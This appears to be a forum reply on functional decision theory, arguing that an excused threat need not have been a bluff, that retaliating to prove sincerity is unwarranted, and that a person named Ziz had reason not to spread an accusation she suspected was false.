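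Contrary to the other reply, a threat the speaker later excuses wasn't necessarily a bluff. She may have meant it and later changed her mind. Or she may have made it before she had formed any intention, which isn't bluffing either, although she may have claimed more than she was entitled to.

A good predictor can betray a sincere speaker who would reconsider as safely as it can betray a bluffer, which is why sincerity matters so little in FDT. But that doesn't mean an agent who was betrayed because the predictor expected her to reconsider should now retaliate to prove she was sincere. The prediction depended on what she would do, and if the best policy was to let such threats lapse, the prediction was correct.

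Ziz had another reason to let this threat lapse, in whole or in part, because she suspected that the accusation she had in mind was false. Even the argument from Rawls that threats create obligations makes an exception for immoral threats, and a threat to spread a false accusation is clearly immoral. FDT has no such exception, because it covers how an agent pursues its aims, not which aims it has. But an agent that cares about not harming people unjustly would count the falsehood as a reason against making the accusation, and would look for another policy that protects its confidences. Ziz had said that she would retaliate, probably with a post, so she could have carried out the threat by truthfully telling people that the other person had broken a confidence.
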